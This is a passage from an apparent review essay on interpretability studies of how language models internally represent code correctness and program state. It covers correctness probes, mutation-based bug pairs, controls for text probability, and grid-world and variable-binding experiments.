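W′ = W − W dᵀ d

The last term is the part of W's output that lies along d. After the success direction was removed, the model failed 83.6 percent of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 19.0 percent for the control. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code.

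The direction may be necessary for generating code of any quality. After it was removed, the model often wrote only comments, or nothing, in place of working programs, and the comments were still relevant to the task. The direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, the tokens that lay out a program. The prompt ends with a comment, `# Solution:`, after which a Python file can continue with another comment or begin a function. If the direction helps the model begin the function, removing it would have this effect, and an answer without code fails every test. Such a direction would also be more active before successes than before failures if the failures include answers that never became a proper function.

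Two measurements would help distinguish the explanations. The researchers could check whether outputs that still contain a complete function fail more often than before. They could also ask the model for a function that deliberately returns the wrong result. If removing the direction prevents that too, the model needs it to write code, not specifically to get code right. The control could also be improved. The control direction came from layer 1 and the success direction from layer 16, and the model may use the layer 1 direction less. A layout direction from the same layer as the success direction, with similar typical activity, would be a better comparison.

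Tahimic and Cheng also measured where the model attends at the end of the prompt. Steering toward success increased the share of attention on the tests by 14.6 percentage points, and steering toward failure reduced it by 12.7. They recommend that programmers include tests in their prompts and spend less effort on elaborate descriptions. But the tests in MBPP also give the function's name and the form of its arguments. A model that doesn't use them may write a working function under the wrong name and fail the tests, so the attention result doesn't establish that the tests help the model reason about correctness.

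### A probe on Qwen3-4B

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports a stronger forecast. The study tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, on 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection with three grades of difficulty. The model solved 178 of them (40.1 percent) at the first attempt.

Di Cicco trained a probe on all 2,560 numbers in the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token, rather than on a single feature. He standardized the numbers, reduced them to the combinations that account for 95 percent of the variance, and fitted a weighted sum. He repeated this with 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets, each time choosing the layer and other settings using only the training tasks. The average AUROC was 0.881.

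Longer problem statements tend to go with harder problems, so the probe could have been measuring length. Di Cicco first checked how well length predicts success by itself, and got an AUROC of 0.657. More flexible models than a weighted sum did no better. He then removed length from the vectors. For each of the 2,560 numbers hⱼ, he fitted a straight line to its relation with the prompt length L in the training tasks, and kept only what the line didn't explain:

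rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ L)

A probe trained on these remainders still reached 0.842, so the linear effect of prompt length explains only a small part of the signal.

Di Cicco controlled only for length, however, and difficulty is a more obvious property to control for. Suppose the three grades were equally common and the model solved 85 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium ones and 5 percent of the hard ones. These invented figures average to the 40 percent that the model achieved. The grade alone would then give an AUROC of 0.87, higher than the probe's score after the correction for length. He had the grades and could have reported the probe's AUROC within each one.

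The model also had to finish each attempt within 1,024 tokens. Some failures may be programs that hit this limit before they were complete, and a probe could predict those by estimating how long a solution has to be.

Di Cicco also wanted to know whether the model's activity shifts in a characteristic direction when a repair is going to succeed. When the first attempt failed, he gave the model its own code and the error output and asked for a repair, up to four times. This would have come closer to detecting a fault, because the prompt now contained a faulty program. But only 20 of the 266 failed tasks ever recovered, 14 of them at the first repair, and he rightly declined to estimate a direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions from 14 cases. This lack of data isn't evidence against such a direction. The model never solved the other 246 tasks, even when given its faulty code and the error,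 so most of the failures that the probe predicted were on tasks the model couldn't solve in this setup.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

The last token of the prompt, where both studies took their readings, carries information about a problem's difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes to predict how hard people had found problems from the contest site Codeforces. The best probe's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ranking. For half the models they tested, the last token was the best place to read difficulty.

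Much of this difficulty can be predicted from the wording of the task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison on LiveCodeBench that Di Cicco's study lacks. It compares probes, which read the model's activity, with a classifier that uses only the words in the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they are. Both predict whether at least one of five attempts will succeed.

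| Model | Probe on activity | Words of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

A classifier that uses only the words comes within a few points of the probe for two models and beats it for the third. One can't subtract these numbers from Di Cicco's because the models and the definition of success differ, but they make it likely that such a classifier would also score far above 0.657 on his tasks.

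Results on factual questions are similar. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) predicted LLaMA-3-8B's errors from the activity of a different, 22.7-million-parameter network that had read the question. The predictions had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, even though the small network contains no information about what LLaMA knows.

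There is evidence that something specific to the model remains after accounting for the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a probe on trivia and tested it on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. Classifiers given only the question did slightly better than the probe on trivia but clearly worse on the new subjects, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the trivia set while the probe had learned something more general. *FactCheckmate* (2024) also attributes its forecasts to the model's hidden states, because a check for an effect of the questions themselves came out near chance. Neither result necessarily applies to programming. The trivia probe failed on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, and writing a program is probably closer to that than to recalling a capital.

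The most direct way to separate self-knowledge from difficulty is to give different models the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested two models of equal size but different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions only model A got right, A's average forecast was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. General difficulty can't explain why each model's forecasts were higher on the questions it got right, so the forecasts contained some self-knowledge. The differences are only five to seven percentage points, however. Repeating the experiment on LiveCodeBench would require two code models of similar strength and the tasks that only one of them solves.

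A clear result there would show that a model represents the limits of its own ability, but not that it can recognize a bug. A programmer may know that she is bad at date arithmetic and still be unable to find the mistake in her date function, while a colleague finds it at once without knowing how she would do on the next task.

To study whether a model recognizes bugs, researchers have to compare several programs written for the same task and measure the model's internal activity after the code is written. Even a partial attempt may not provide enough information. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of a coding agent's run. By that point, the agent had already edited code in about a third of the runs in their main dataset. The small model's AUROC between attempts at the same task was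 0.50, no better than chance. But it had access only to the text of the run, and a probe on the agent's internal activity after the program is finished might do better.

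## Programs that differ only in the bug

When two programs are written for the same task, a signal that separates them can't be a prediction made from the task's difficulty before the code was written. If the programs differ only in the bug, the signal can't come from length, style or variable names either. Such pairs are therefore the best test of whether a model's activity follows the bug or something that usually comes with it.

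### A natural failure and a matched one

Naturally occurring wrong programs rarely match the right ones this closely. Task 121 in HumanEval asks for the sum of all odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compare a language model's failed attempt with the reference solution, the correct program that comes with the benchmark. With the variables renamed, the two programs are:

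```python
# Failed attempt
def add_odd(values):
    total = 0
    for pos in range(1, len(values), 2):
        if values[pos] % 2 != 0:
            total += values[pos]
    return total

# Reference solution
def add_odd(values):
    return sum([n for k, n in enumerate(values) if k % 2 == 0 and n % 2 == 1])
```

For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the reference solution adds 5 and 7 and returns 12. The failed attempt starts at position 1 instead of 0, so it checks 8 and 1 and returns 1. This is the only bug, but the programs also differ in length, in variable names, and in how they check for odd numbers, and one uses a loop while the other uses a single expression. If a model's activity differs between the programs, any of these differences could be the reason.

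A buggy version matched to the reference solution would differ by only one character, with `k % 2 == 0` changed to `k % 2 == 1`. It would also return 1 for this list.

### A direction for correctness

Ribeiro and Devanbu studied natural failures. They gave a model each task twice, once with the reference solution and once with a failed attempt, and recorded the residual stream at the last token each time. They computed one direction per layer from the differences between the two recordings and kept the layer that worked best on separate validation tasks. They scored a new program by measuring how far its vector extends along that layer's direction.

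Their main test was to pick the reference solution from a set of four programs, where the other three were failed attempts by other language models. The tasks came from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require external libraries. They compared the direction with two simpler signals: the average log probability the model assigns to the program's tokens, and the model's stated confidence, given either on a scale from "very low" to "very high" or as true or false. The table shows how often each signal selected the reference solution, using the better form of stated confidence. Guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time.

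| Model | BigCodeBench: probability | BigCodeBench: stated confidence | BigCodeBench: direction | HumanEval: probability | HumanEval: stated confidence | HumanEval: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 21.3% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 36.8% | 7.0% | 60.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 21.3% | 28.9% | 41.4% |
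| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The best results for each model and benchmark range from 41 to 63 percent. Qwen had the highest, 63.0 percent on HumanEval, with a direction fitted on a few tasks generated by another language model. The direction beat both alternatives for every model, although it was fitted on only 15 HumanEval tasks or 46 BigCodeBench tasks.

On BigCodeBench, the models assigned the reference solution the highest probability of the four programs only 5 or 6 percent of the time, far below chance. One likely reason is that the reference solutions come from the benchmark and all the wrong programs come from language models, which may write in a style to which other language models assign high probability. A program's origin alone therefore shows whether it is correct in this test, so a direction fitted on such pairs could identify the origin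 instead of the bug.

A second experiment by Ribeiro and Devanbu removes this cue, because each model ranks ten of its own programs. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on that benchmark did worse than random ranking for all four models. The published percentages correspond to about 51 correct first choices in 1,468 attempts, compared with 68 for random ranking. A direction fitted on the made-up tasks, where the same language model had written both the right and the wrong solutions, got about 81. These counts are small, and few of the comparisons in this experiment were statistically significant, but they fit the idea that origin accounted for much of the success in the earlier choice among four candidates. On HumanEval, the direction fitted on that benchmark did better than random ranking for Mistral and Qwen, the same for CodeLlama and worse for OpenCoder.

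### 576 ways to build the direction

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, August 2026) used the same four models and two benchmarks to test how much such results depend on how researchers build the direction.

They compared two methods of construction. Let cᵢ be the vector for the right program in pair i, wᵢ the vector for the wrong one, and δᵢ = cᵢ − wᵢ their difference. The mean-difference method subtracts one average from the other:

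v = c̄ − w̄

Principal component analysis (PCA), which the earlier study used, first subtracts the average difference δ̄ from every δᵢ. It then finds the direction of length one along which the remaining differences vary most:

v = the unit vector u that maximizes Σᵢ [u · (δᵢ − δ̄)]²

Subtracting the mean before PCA can remove the shift that the researcher is looking for. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Both shift by 2 toward the correct program along the first coordinate, and their mean is (2, 0). Subtracting that mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns (0, 1), a direction along which the two differences have opposite signs. The shared shift would survive if the order of subtraction varied from pair to pair. Whether the direction v comes from the mean difference or from PCA, the score of a new program with vector h is h · v / ‖v‖, though the sign of v may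 need to be flipped first if it comes from PCA.

Ribeiro and colleagues also varied the prompt. A neutral prompt contains only the task and the program. A concept prompt asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code. A function prompt tells the model to write either a correct implementation, followed by the correct program, or an incorrect one, followed by the incorrect program. Because the instruction reveals whether the program is correct, they used function prompts only to fit the direction. A direction fitted this way may still partly reflect the word "incorrect" in the instruction.

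The remaining choices were whether to read the last token or average over the program's tokens, and whether to fit the direction on the test benchmark, on a set of beginner exercises called MBPP+, or on the made-up tasks. Two methods, two reading positions, three prompts for fitting, two for testing, three sources of fitting data, two benchmarks and four models make 576 configurations.

No configuration was best throughout. The mean difference generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but the best reading position depended on the benchmark. With neutral prompts and the mean difference, the accuracies across the four models were:

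| Reading position | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the program | 71–77% | 50–64% |
| Last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |

The choice of fitting data accounted for 75 percent of the variance in accuracy on BigCodeBench but only 18 percent on HumanEval. The configuration from the earlier study now scored 40 to 43 percent on BigCodeBench, down from 50 to 56 percent, probably because of a small change in how Ribeiro and colleagues assembled the prompts.

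The best scores are well above those of the earlier study, so the models' activity contains more information about which program is the reference solution than the first direction captured. But the scores depend on the prompt and reading position more than they should if each model had one dominant direction for correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that what such a direction captures depends on the model, the configuration and the programs used to fit it.

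### Breaking programs on purpose

Ribeiro and colleagues expected a better direction from pairs without incidental differences. To make such pairs, they borrowed a method from mutation testing, in which programmers insert small faults into working code to see whether their tests catch them. A program with an inserted fault is a mutant. They used 20 mutation operators, among them:

- replacing an arithmetic operator: `a + b` becomes `a - b`
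- changing a constant: `x = 5` becomes `x = 6`
- using the wrong variable: `a = b` becomes `a = c`
- reversing a condition: `if x` becomes `if not x`
- returning a fixed value: `return x` becomes `return None`
- deleting a statement

The tool that made these changes checked types first, so it never put a minus sign between two strings, which would only cause a TypeError. Ribeiro and colleagues then ran each benchmark's tests on its mutants and kept the ones that failed, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

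To check whether the direction depends on how the code looks, the researchers also had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite the mutants without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables. They kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. This left 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

The table shows results for the mean-difference method, averaged over models, prompts and reading positions. Held-out pairs are new pairs of the same kind as those used for fitting. The benchmark columns again give results for the choice among four.

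| Direction fitted on | Held-out pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failures from the test benchmark | – | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+ | – | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Made-up tasks | – | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| BigCodeBench mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| BigCodeBench mutants and rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval mutants | 71.6% | 22.2% | 47.6% |
| HumanEval mutants and rewrites | 71.1% | 21.3% | 48.5% |

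Fitting a direction on programs that differ only in the bug did not make it better at picking the correct program from real attempts. On BigCodeBench, this direction separates a correct program from its mutant in 83.3 percent of cases but does worse than chance on real attempts. On HumanEval, it does almost as well as the direction fitted on natural failures.

The 83.3 percent score is partly due to the test format, since these tests appear to be choices between two programs, where guessing is right half the time. If the scores of right and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width, 83.3 percent would correspond to about 66 percent in a choice among four. That is still far above 19.6 percent, so the difference in test format doesn't fully explain the gap.

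Part of the gap comes from the choice of layer, because the layer that best separates mutants isn't the one that best ranks real attempts. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on BigCodeBench itself, accuracy rose from 19.6 to 32.9 percent. Even the best layer gave only 36.8 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for the direction fitted on natural failures. Using PCA, or fitting on every mutant instead of one per task, barely changed how well the direction transferred.

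The pairs are also less closely matched than intended. About 31 percent of the BigCodeBench mutants are shorter than the original because a statement was deleted. Code such as `if True:` or a bare `return None` looks odd in any context. Some deletions also leave a variable undefined, so some mutants raise an error while others have silent bugs, and the published accuracies don't separate the two. On HumanEval, the most common mutation is a changed constant, which resembles the real mistake in task 121. This may be one reason the direction transfers better there.

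Another problem is that Qwen rewrote only faulty programs, so traces of its style could themselves indicate a bug. A balanced experiment would rewrite the correct programs in the same way. However, adding the rewrites hardly changed the results, so there is no sign that the direction relied on such traces.

### Why the direction might not transfer

The failure on BigCodeBench has at least five possible explanations. The direction may register the oddness of a small edit instead of the fault. Natural failures may not share a single direction. The models may be too small to represent correctness in general. A direction may be the wrong form for this information, since it can only add up evidence and can't represent, for instance, that a line is wrong only in combination with another. The choice among real attempts may also depend mostly on their origin, which a direction fitted on mutants would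 not be expected to track.

Ribeiro and colleagues favor the explanation that the pairs don't match the test. A mutant is a damaged copy of the right program, while a real failure is an independent attempt that may use a different algorithm. The direction fitted on natural failures supports this explanation because it worked on tasks it had not been fitted on. Whatever it captures is linear, common to many failures, and present in models of this size. That would count against three of the other explanations if the direction captures correctness, but not if it captures the program's origin.

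The BigCodeBench results fit the origin explanation fairly well. The directions that scored clearly above 25 percent came from pairs that matched a benchmark's own solution with a language model's failed one. When both programs had the same source, as with the made-up tasks and the mutants, accuracy was at or below chance. The rewrites are weak evidence against this explanation. They gave only the faulty programs a language model's style and didn't improve transfer, but renaming a variable may leave most of the original style in place.

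Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested six methods, including the one from the first study, on two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model judged its own programs, so a method could not succeed by detecting who wrote them. They computed the AUROC within problems, which measures how well a method separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. When they fitted the methods on one programming language and tested them on another, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64 for both models. Without a change of language, the trained methods reached 0.69 to 0.78 on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two. So a model can contain a moderately good signal for comparing attempts, but the signal may not carry over to another language, and model size alone doesn't predict its strength.

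Campos and colleagues also fitted a classifier on six learned dimensions instead of one direction, but it was no better than the best simpler method at predicting whether programs in a new language were correct. The classifier still used a weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the model represents correctness nonlinearly.

The lack of a common direction may also be related to the model's size. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a common direction. Similarly, wrong loop bounds and missing special cases might have separate directions in a 7-billion-parameter model and a common one in a larger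 model.

Each explanation predicts a different experimental result:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| The direction registers odd edits | Make odd but harmless edits, such as `a + b + 0` for numbers | The score drops as much as for a real bug |
| Natural failures have no common direction | Sort them by type of fault and fit a direction for each type | Each direction works on its own type only |
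| The models are too small | Repeat the study on several sizes of one model family | Transfer improves steadily with size |
| A direction is the wrong form | Fit a small nonlinear classifier on the same mutants | The classifier transfers and the direction doesn't |
| Real attempts differ in origin | Have one model write all four programs | Directions fitted on natural failures lose their advantage |

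Another useful test would use natural mistakes that can be fixed with small edits. *SemGuard* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs a contest participant's wrong submission with the same person's later correct one. It includes only pairs with a similarity above 0.9 and excludes programs that failed because of syntax or runtime errors, so the remaining faults raise no errors. If a direction fitted on mutants worked on these pairs, it would detect some real mistakes, and its failure on BigCodeBench would come from the larger differences between independent attempts. If it failed here too, the more likely problem would be that it was fitted on artificial faults.

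None of these tests would show that the model uses the direction. Ribeiro and colleagues read the models' activity without changing it. Campos and colleagues did intervene, and their results show why use and accuracy need separate tests. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, they found six dimensions that controlled the model's verdict on a program. Copying the values of these dimensions from one run to another produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time. Yet when the programming language changed, the dimensions were no better than random ones at predicting whether the verdict was right.

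### Controlling for improbable text

Even when two programs differ only in the bug, a feature can sometimes tell them apart because the buggy line may be less probable text. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) used a statistical language model to examine about 8,300 bug fixes from ten Java projects, and found that buggy code tended to be less predictable and became more predictable after the repair. A direction that tracks how improbable code is would therefore separate many correct programs from their buggy versions without representing what either one does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same concern about probes for truth, which may track likelihood instead of belief.

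If mutants are usually less probable than the original program, a direction fitted on them would rank probable code higher. This could also help explain why transfer to BigCodeBench is worse than guessing, since the most probable of the four programs there is almost always wrong. The HumanEval results fit this idea too, because the mutant directions were more accurate for the models where probability was more accurate. The most probable program was the reference solution about 37 percent of the time for Qwen and OpenCoder, whose mutant directions reached 61 and 53 percent. For Mistral and CodeLlama, it was the reference solution 21 percent of the time, and the mutant directions reached 39 and 38 percent. But Qwen and OpenCoder are also better at programming, which could explain both differences. The mutant direction also did better than probability for all four models on both benchmarks,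 so it can't be a measure of probability alone.

A proper control starts with the average log probability of each program x, which has T tokens:

ℓ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | task, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A small edit can have little effect on a program's average log probability. If one token in a function of 100 tokens drops in probability from 0.5 to 0.01, its log probability falls by 3.9, but the average falls by only 0.04, leaving aside any effect on later tokens. The researcher should therefore also record the probability of the least probable token in each program. A simple baseline would then choose the more probable program of each pair. If this baseline were right 80 percent of the time, a direction that was right 83 percent of the time would add little.

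Another option is to remove the linear effect of average token probability from the model's activity, as Di Cicco did for prompt length. If a direction still detects bugs afterward, it doesn't depend on that effect, but it could depend on a nonlinear effect of probability or on a single surprising token.

The most informative pairs are those in which the faulty program is more probable than the correct one. Suppose the correct program is more probable in 800 of 1,000 pairs. A direction that is right on 95 percent of those pairs and only 36 percent of the other 200 would still be right on about 83 percent overall, even though it does worse than guessing when the faulty program is more probable.

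Marks and Tegmark used this kind of reversal for statements about cities. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 in their negated city statements and 0.85 in the positive ones. They also built a set of texts that are neither true nor false and end in either a very likely or an unlikely word, so that a probe trained on them can learn only probability.

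A researcher could collect coding tasks that differ slightly from familiar ones. If the task is to add all the numbers in a list except the last, a model may well assign a higher probability to `sum(xs)` than to the correct program, `sum(xs[:-1])`. A direction that consistently picked out the correct program in such pairs would be responding to more than the text's probability.

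## Grid-world programs and whether a model tracks what code does

A model needs information about what `sum(xs[:-1])` and `sum(xs)` do to choose the first where the second is the more probable text. The argument behind the octopus thought experiment implies that training on text can't supply that information. The argument also has a version about code, which is easier to test because a computer can check what a program does.

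### The Java argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as whatever one can observe of a language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. They take the meaning of a Java program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs. Their argument then has three premises:

1. A language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It receives only the code, without a compiler, compiled instructions, or sample inputs and outputs.
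2. For a learner that has never observed inputs and outputs, the text of Java programs contains no information on how to execute them.
3. A system that has learned the meaning of Java can execute Java programs.

So the model can't learn what the programs mean, regardless of its architecture or how long it trains. Bender and Koller admit that asking such a model to run a program would be unfair. They say this is their point, since the test is unfair only because of what the training data lack.

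The second premise is the most disputable. One argument for it is that if the designers of Java swapped the meanings of `+` and `-` after programmers had written all this code, the files and any model trained on them would stay the same, even though many programs would return different results. An argument against it is that programmers would have written different files if the swap had come first. They put `+` next to names like `total` because it adds, so the text reflects what the operator does, at least for a learner that can connect `total` with sums.

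The first premise doesn't hold for real models, because code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a model could conceivably learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer equipped it to identify and interpret them. One can check this condition by giving an ordinary transformer nothing but programs with their inputs and outputs.

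### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran such an experiment with Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The programs used five commands. `move` advances the robot one square unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. There were no loops or conditions, so every command in a program ran exactly once.

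The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the text showed five input grids and the five output grids that the program produces from them, but not the intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict this text token by token, then gave it new pairs of grids and had it write the programs. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of its programs turned all five inputs into the right outputs.

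To find out whether the model represented the missing grids, Jin and Rinard recorded its activity before each command it wrote, averaged over the layers. They also ran the unfinished program to get the robot's true state after that command. They then used probes to predict from the activity which direction the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. If a probe were right 80 percent of the time about direction, 90 percent about position and 70 percent about obstacles, its score would be (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7)^(1/3), or about 80 percent.

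For the first half of training, about 10 percent of the model's programs were correct. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` commands whatever the task. The probe scores from this period mean little, because a probe can easily learn the states of a few repeated programs. In the third quarter, the programs became varied and the probe scores reached their lowest point. Only 25 percent of programs were correct by the end of that quarter. In the last quarter, the probe scores and the share of correct programs rose together. Over the second half of training, a linear probe's score accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the share of correct programs. At the end, the linear probe scored 63.2 percent, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1 percent, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3 percent.

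### Changing what the commands mean

A probe can learn to do the tracking itself. If the model's activity contained only the starting grid and a list of the commands, a probe trained on true states could learn to run the commands. Jin and Rinard designed a control for this possibility:

1. Keep the model's programs and the recorded activity as they are.
2. Assign new meanings to the commands and run the same programs again from the same starting grids.
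3. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activity.
4. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

If the activity contained only a list of commands, both probes should do equally well, because the list favors neither set of meanings. If the activity contains the robot's original state, the new probe should do worse.

Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings. The "flip" set swaps left and right turns. In the "adversarial" set, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Normally it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under the flip meanings it ends one square to the west, facing west, and under the adversarial ones it ends one square to the north, facing west. The scores were:

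| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings. The adversarial gap is larger but harder to interpret, because four of the five commands turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two under the original ones. The robot's direction therefore changes more often, which could make it harder to predict even for a probe that had only a list of commands. In a variant of the experiment, most of the adversarial gap came from direction.

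The flip set is a fairer control because it contains the same number of turns and moves as the original. The gap on this set is only 2 to 6 points, but it was close to zero early in training and grew as the model wrote more correct programs, which supports Jin and Rinard's explanation. The gap may also understate what the model represents, because the flipped path mirrors the original when no obstacle interferes, so a probe could compute one from the other.

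The scores for the new meanings are still high, so the activity probably also contains much of the list of commands. The probe with two hidden layers scored 85.6 percent on the state one command earlier, and 82.5 percent when the commands had their adversarial meanings. The control is evidence that the model stores more than a list, but it doesn't show that the model fully works out each state.

Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model was recalling states from its training text. Every training program had at least six commands, so the text never showed the result of running only one to five. Yet the probe with one hidden layer identified the robot's position correctly 92.9 percent of the time after one command and 74.9 percent after five. One would expect this decline if the model works through the commands and its errors add up. For direction, the two simpler probes were most accurate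 at six commands, the shortest length in the training text, so the model probably recalls some states as well.

The variant mentioned above blanked out the output grids and made the model read the original programs. The flip gap almost disappeared. For the state one command earlier, the probe with one hidden layer scored 79.8 percent with the original meanings and 79.5 percent with the flipped ones. The model had never seen blank outputs in training, which may explain part of this. When the outputs were visible, the model may also have worked out the intermediate states partly from the intended result, which would differ from running a program forward.

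### Grounding, scale and use

Bender and Koller could accept all of this without giving up their argument, because every training example came with the inputs and outputs that their Java model lacks. The experiment does count against their added condition, because nobody equipped this transformer to identify or interpret the grids. It learned to use them through ordinary next-token prediction.

Text from real programming also includes some results of running code. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that linear RNNs, another type of network, can learn to track a changing state from code if print statements show the intermediate values. But real code rarely prints so many of its values. If a program branches on a random number or a reply from another computer, its text doesn't determine which state comes next.

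Karel's small size limits the result further. The programs had no variables, loops or functions, where many real bugs occur. The training set also contained only programs that did what their grids required, so the model never encountered a bug, and the experiment can't show that it would recognize one.

Finally, Jin and Rinard never changed the robot's represented position to see whether the model would write a different next command. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did make such changes, in a small transformer that they had trained to follow variables. Their programs had 17 lines, but a shorter one illustrates the task:

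```
k = 2
b = 5
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

On the last line, the model has to give the value of `w`, which is 2. To find where the model keeps this value, the researchers ran the model on a second program that differed only in the original number, for instance with `k = 7`. They then copied the activity at one token and layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 2 to 7, that activity affected the answer. In many programs, the places where copying changed the answer followed the chain of assignments, from the number through the right-hand sides of the later lines to the question at the end. The model was therefore using the value it carried from line to line.

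The same model also relied on shortcuts. Early in training it was right 12 percent of the time, about the same as guessing a digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because it had learned to answer with the number in the first or second line, where the random generator often put the right one. Later it learned to follow the chain and was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but it kept the shortcuts. When the answer to a longer chain was in the first line, the model still sent that number almost directly to the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that it had built the general method on top of the shortcuts and overrode them only when necessary.

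### Addition and variable types in large models

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary that contains the code error feature also contains one for addition, 1M/697189. Templeton and colleagues found it active on the name of a function that adds its arguments, and inactive on the same name when the function multiplies. Their most informative example is this program:

```python
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y

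def goo(x, y):
    return x * y

def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)

tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

The feature is active on `bar`, even though its definition contains no plus sign. If `bar` calls `goo` instead, the feature is inactive there. The two programs differ by one letter and both contain an addition, so the presence of a plus sign can't explain the difference. The model must somehow connect `bar` to the function it calls, and that function to what it computes.

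The feature also affects the output. It was among the ten features that contributed most when Claude worked out the result of calling an addition function. The researchers then asked Claude for the output of a multiplication function called with 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. With the addition feature clamped at five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said the function returned the sum of its arguments, although the code showed multiplication. This is closer than the invented traceback to a change in what Claude took the code to do, because both the number and the explanation fit addition.

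The feature could still depend on the plus sign indirectly. The model might label `foo` as adding because of the `+` and carry that label over to `bar`. The label would then be wrong for a function that returns `x + y - y` and missing for one that returns `sum([x, y])`, so testing both would show whether the feature follows the operator or the result. The `add` function that subtracts would also be a useful test. If the feature is active on the name but not at the end of the definition, later layers would have the two pieces of information they need to detect a silent bug.

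Language models also represent some information about code similarly across programming languages. Programmers declare an integer with `int x` in Java and `var x int` in Go. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that carry the type to the variable's name in Python, Java and Go alike. These heads appeared in all three open models they studied, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. Probes trained to read the type in one language were right 72 to 100 percent of the time in another.

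North and colleagues also switched these heads off. On Python code, the accuracy of the Python probes fell from 100 percent to between 30 and 55 percent. The Java probes still scored 85 to 98 percent on Java code, so some information specific to Java remained. The abstract also mentions function scope, which determines where in a program a name is valid, but the experiments cover only types. The type of each variable is written beside its name, so the model only has to move that information. A detector for `add(1, "2")` would need type information, but following a value that changes is harder.

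### Shortcuts in tracking state

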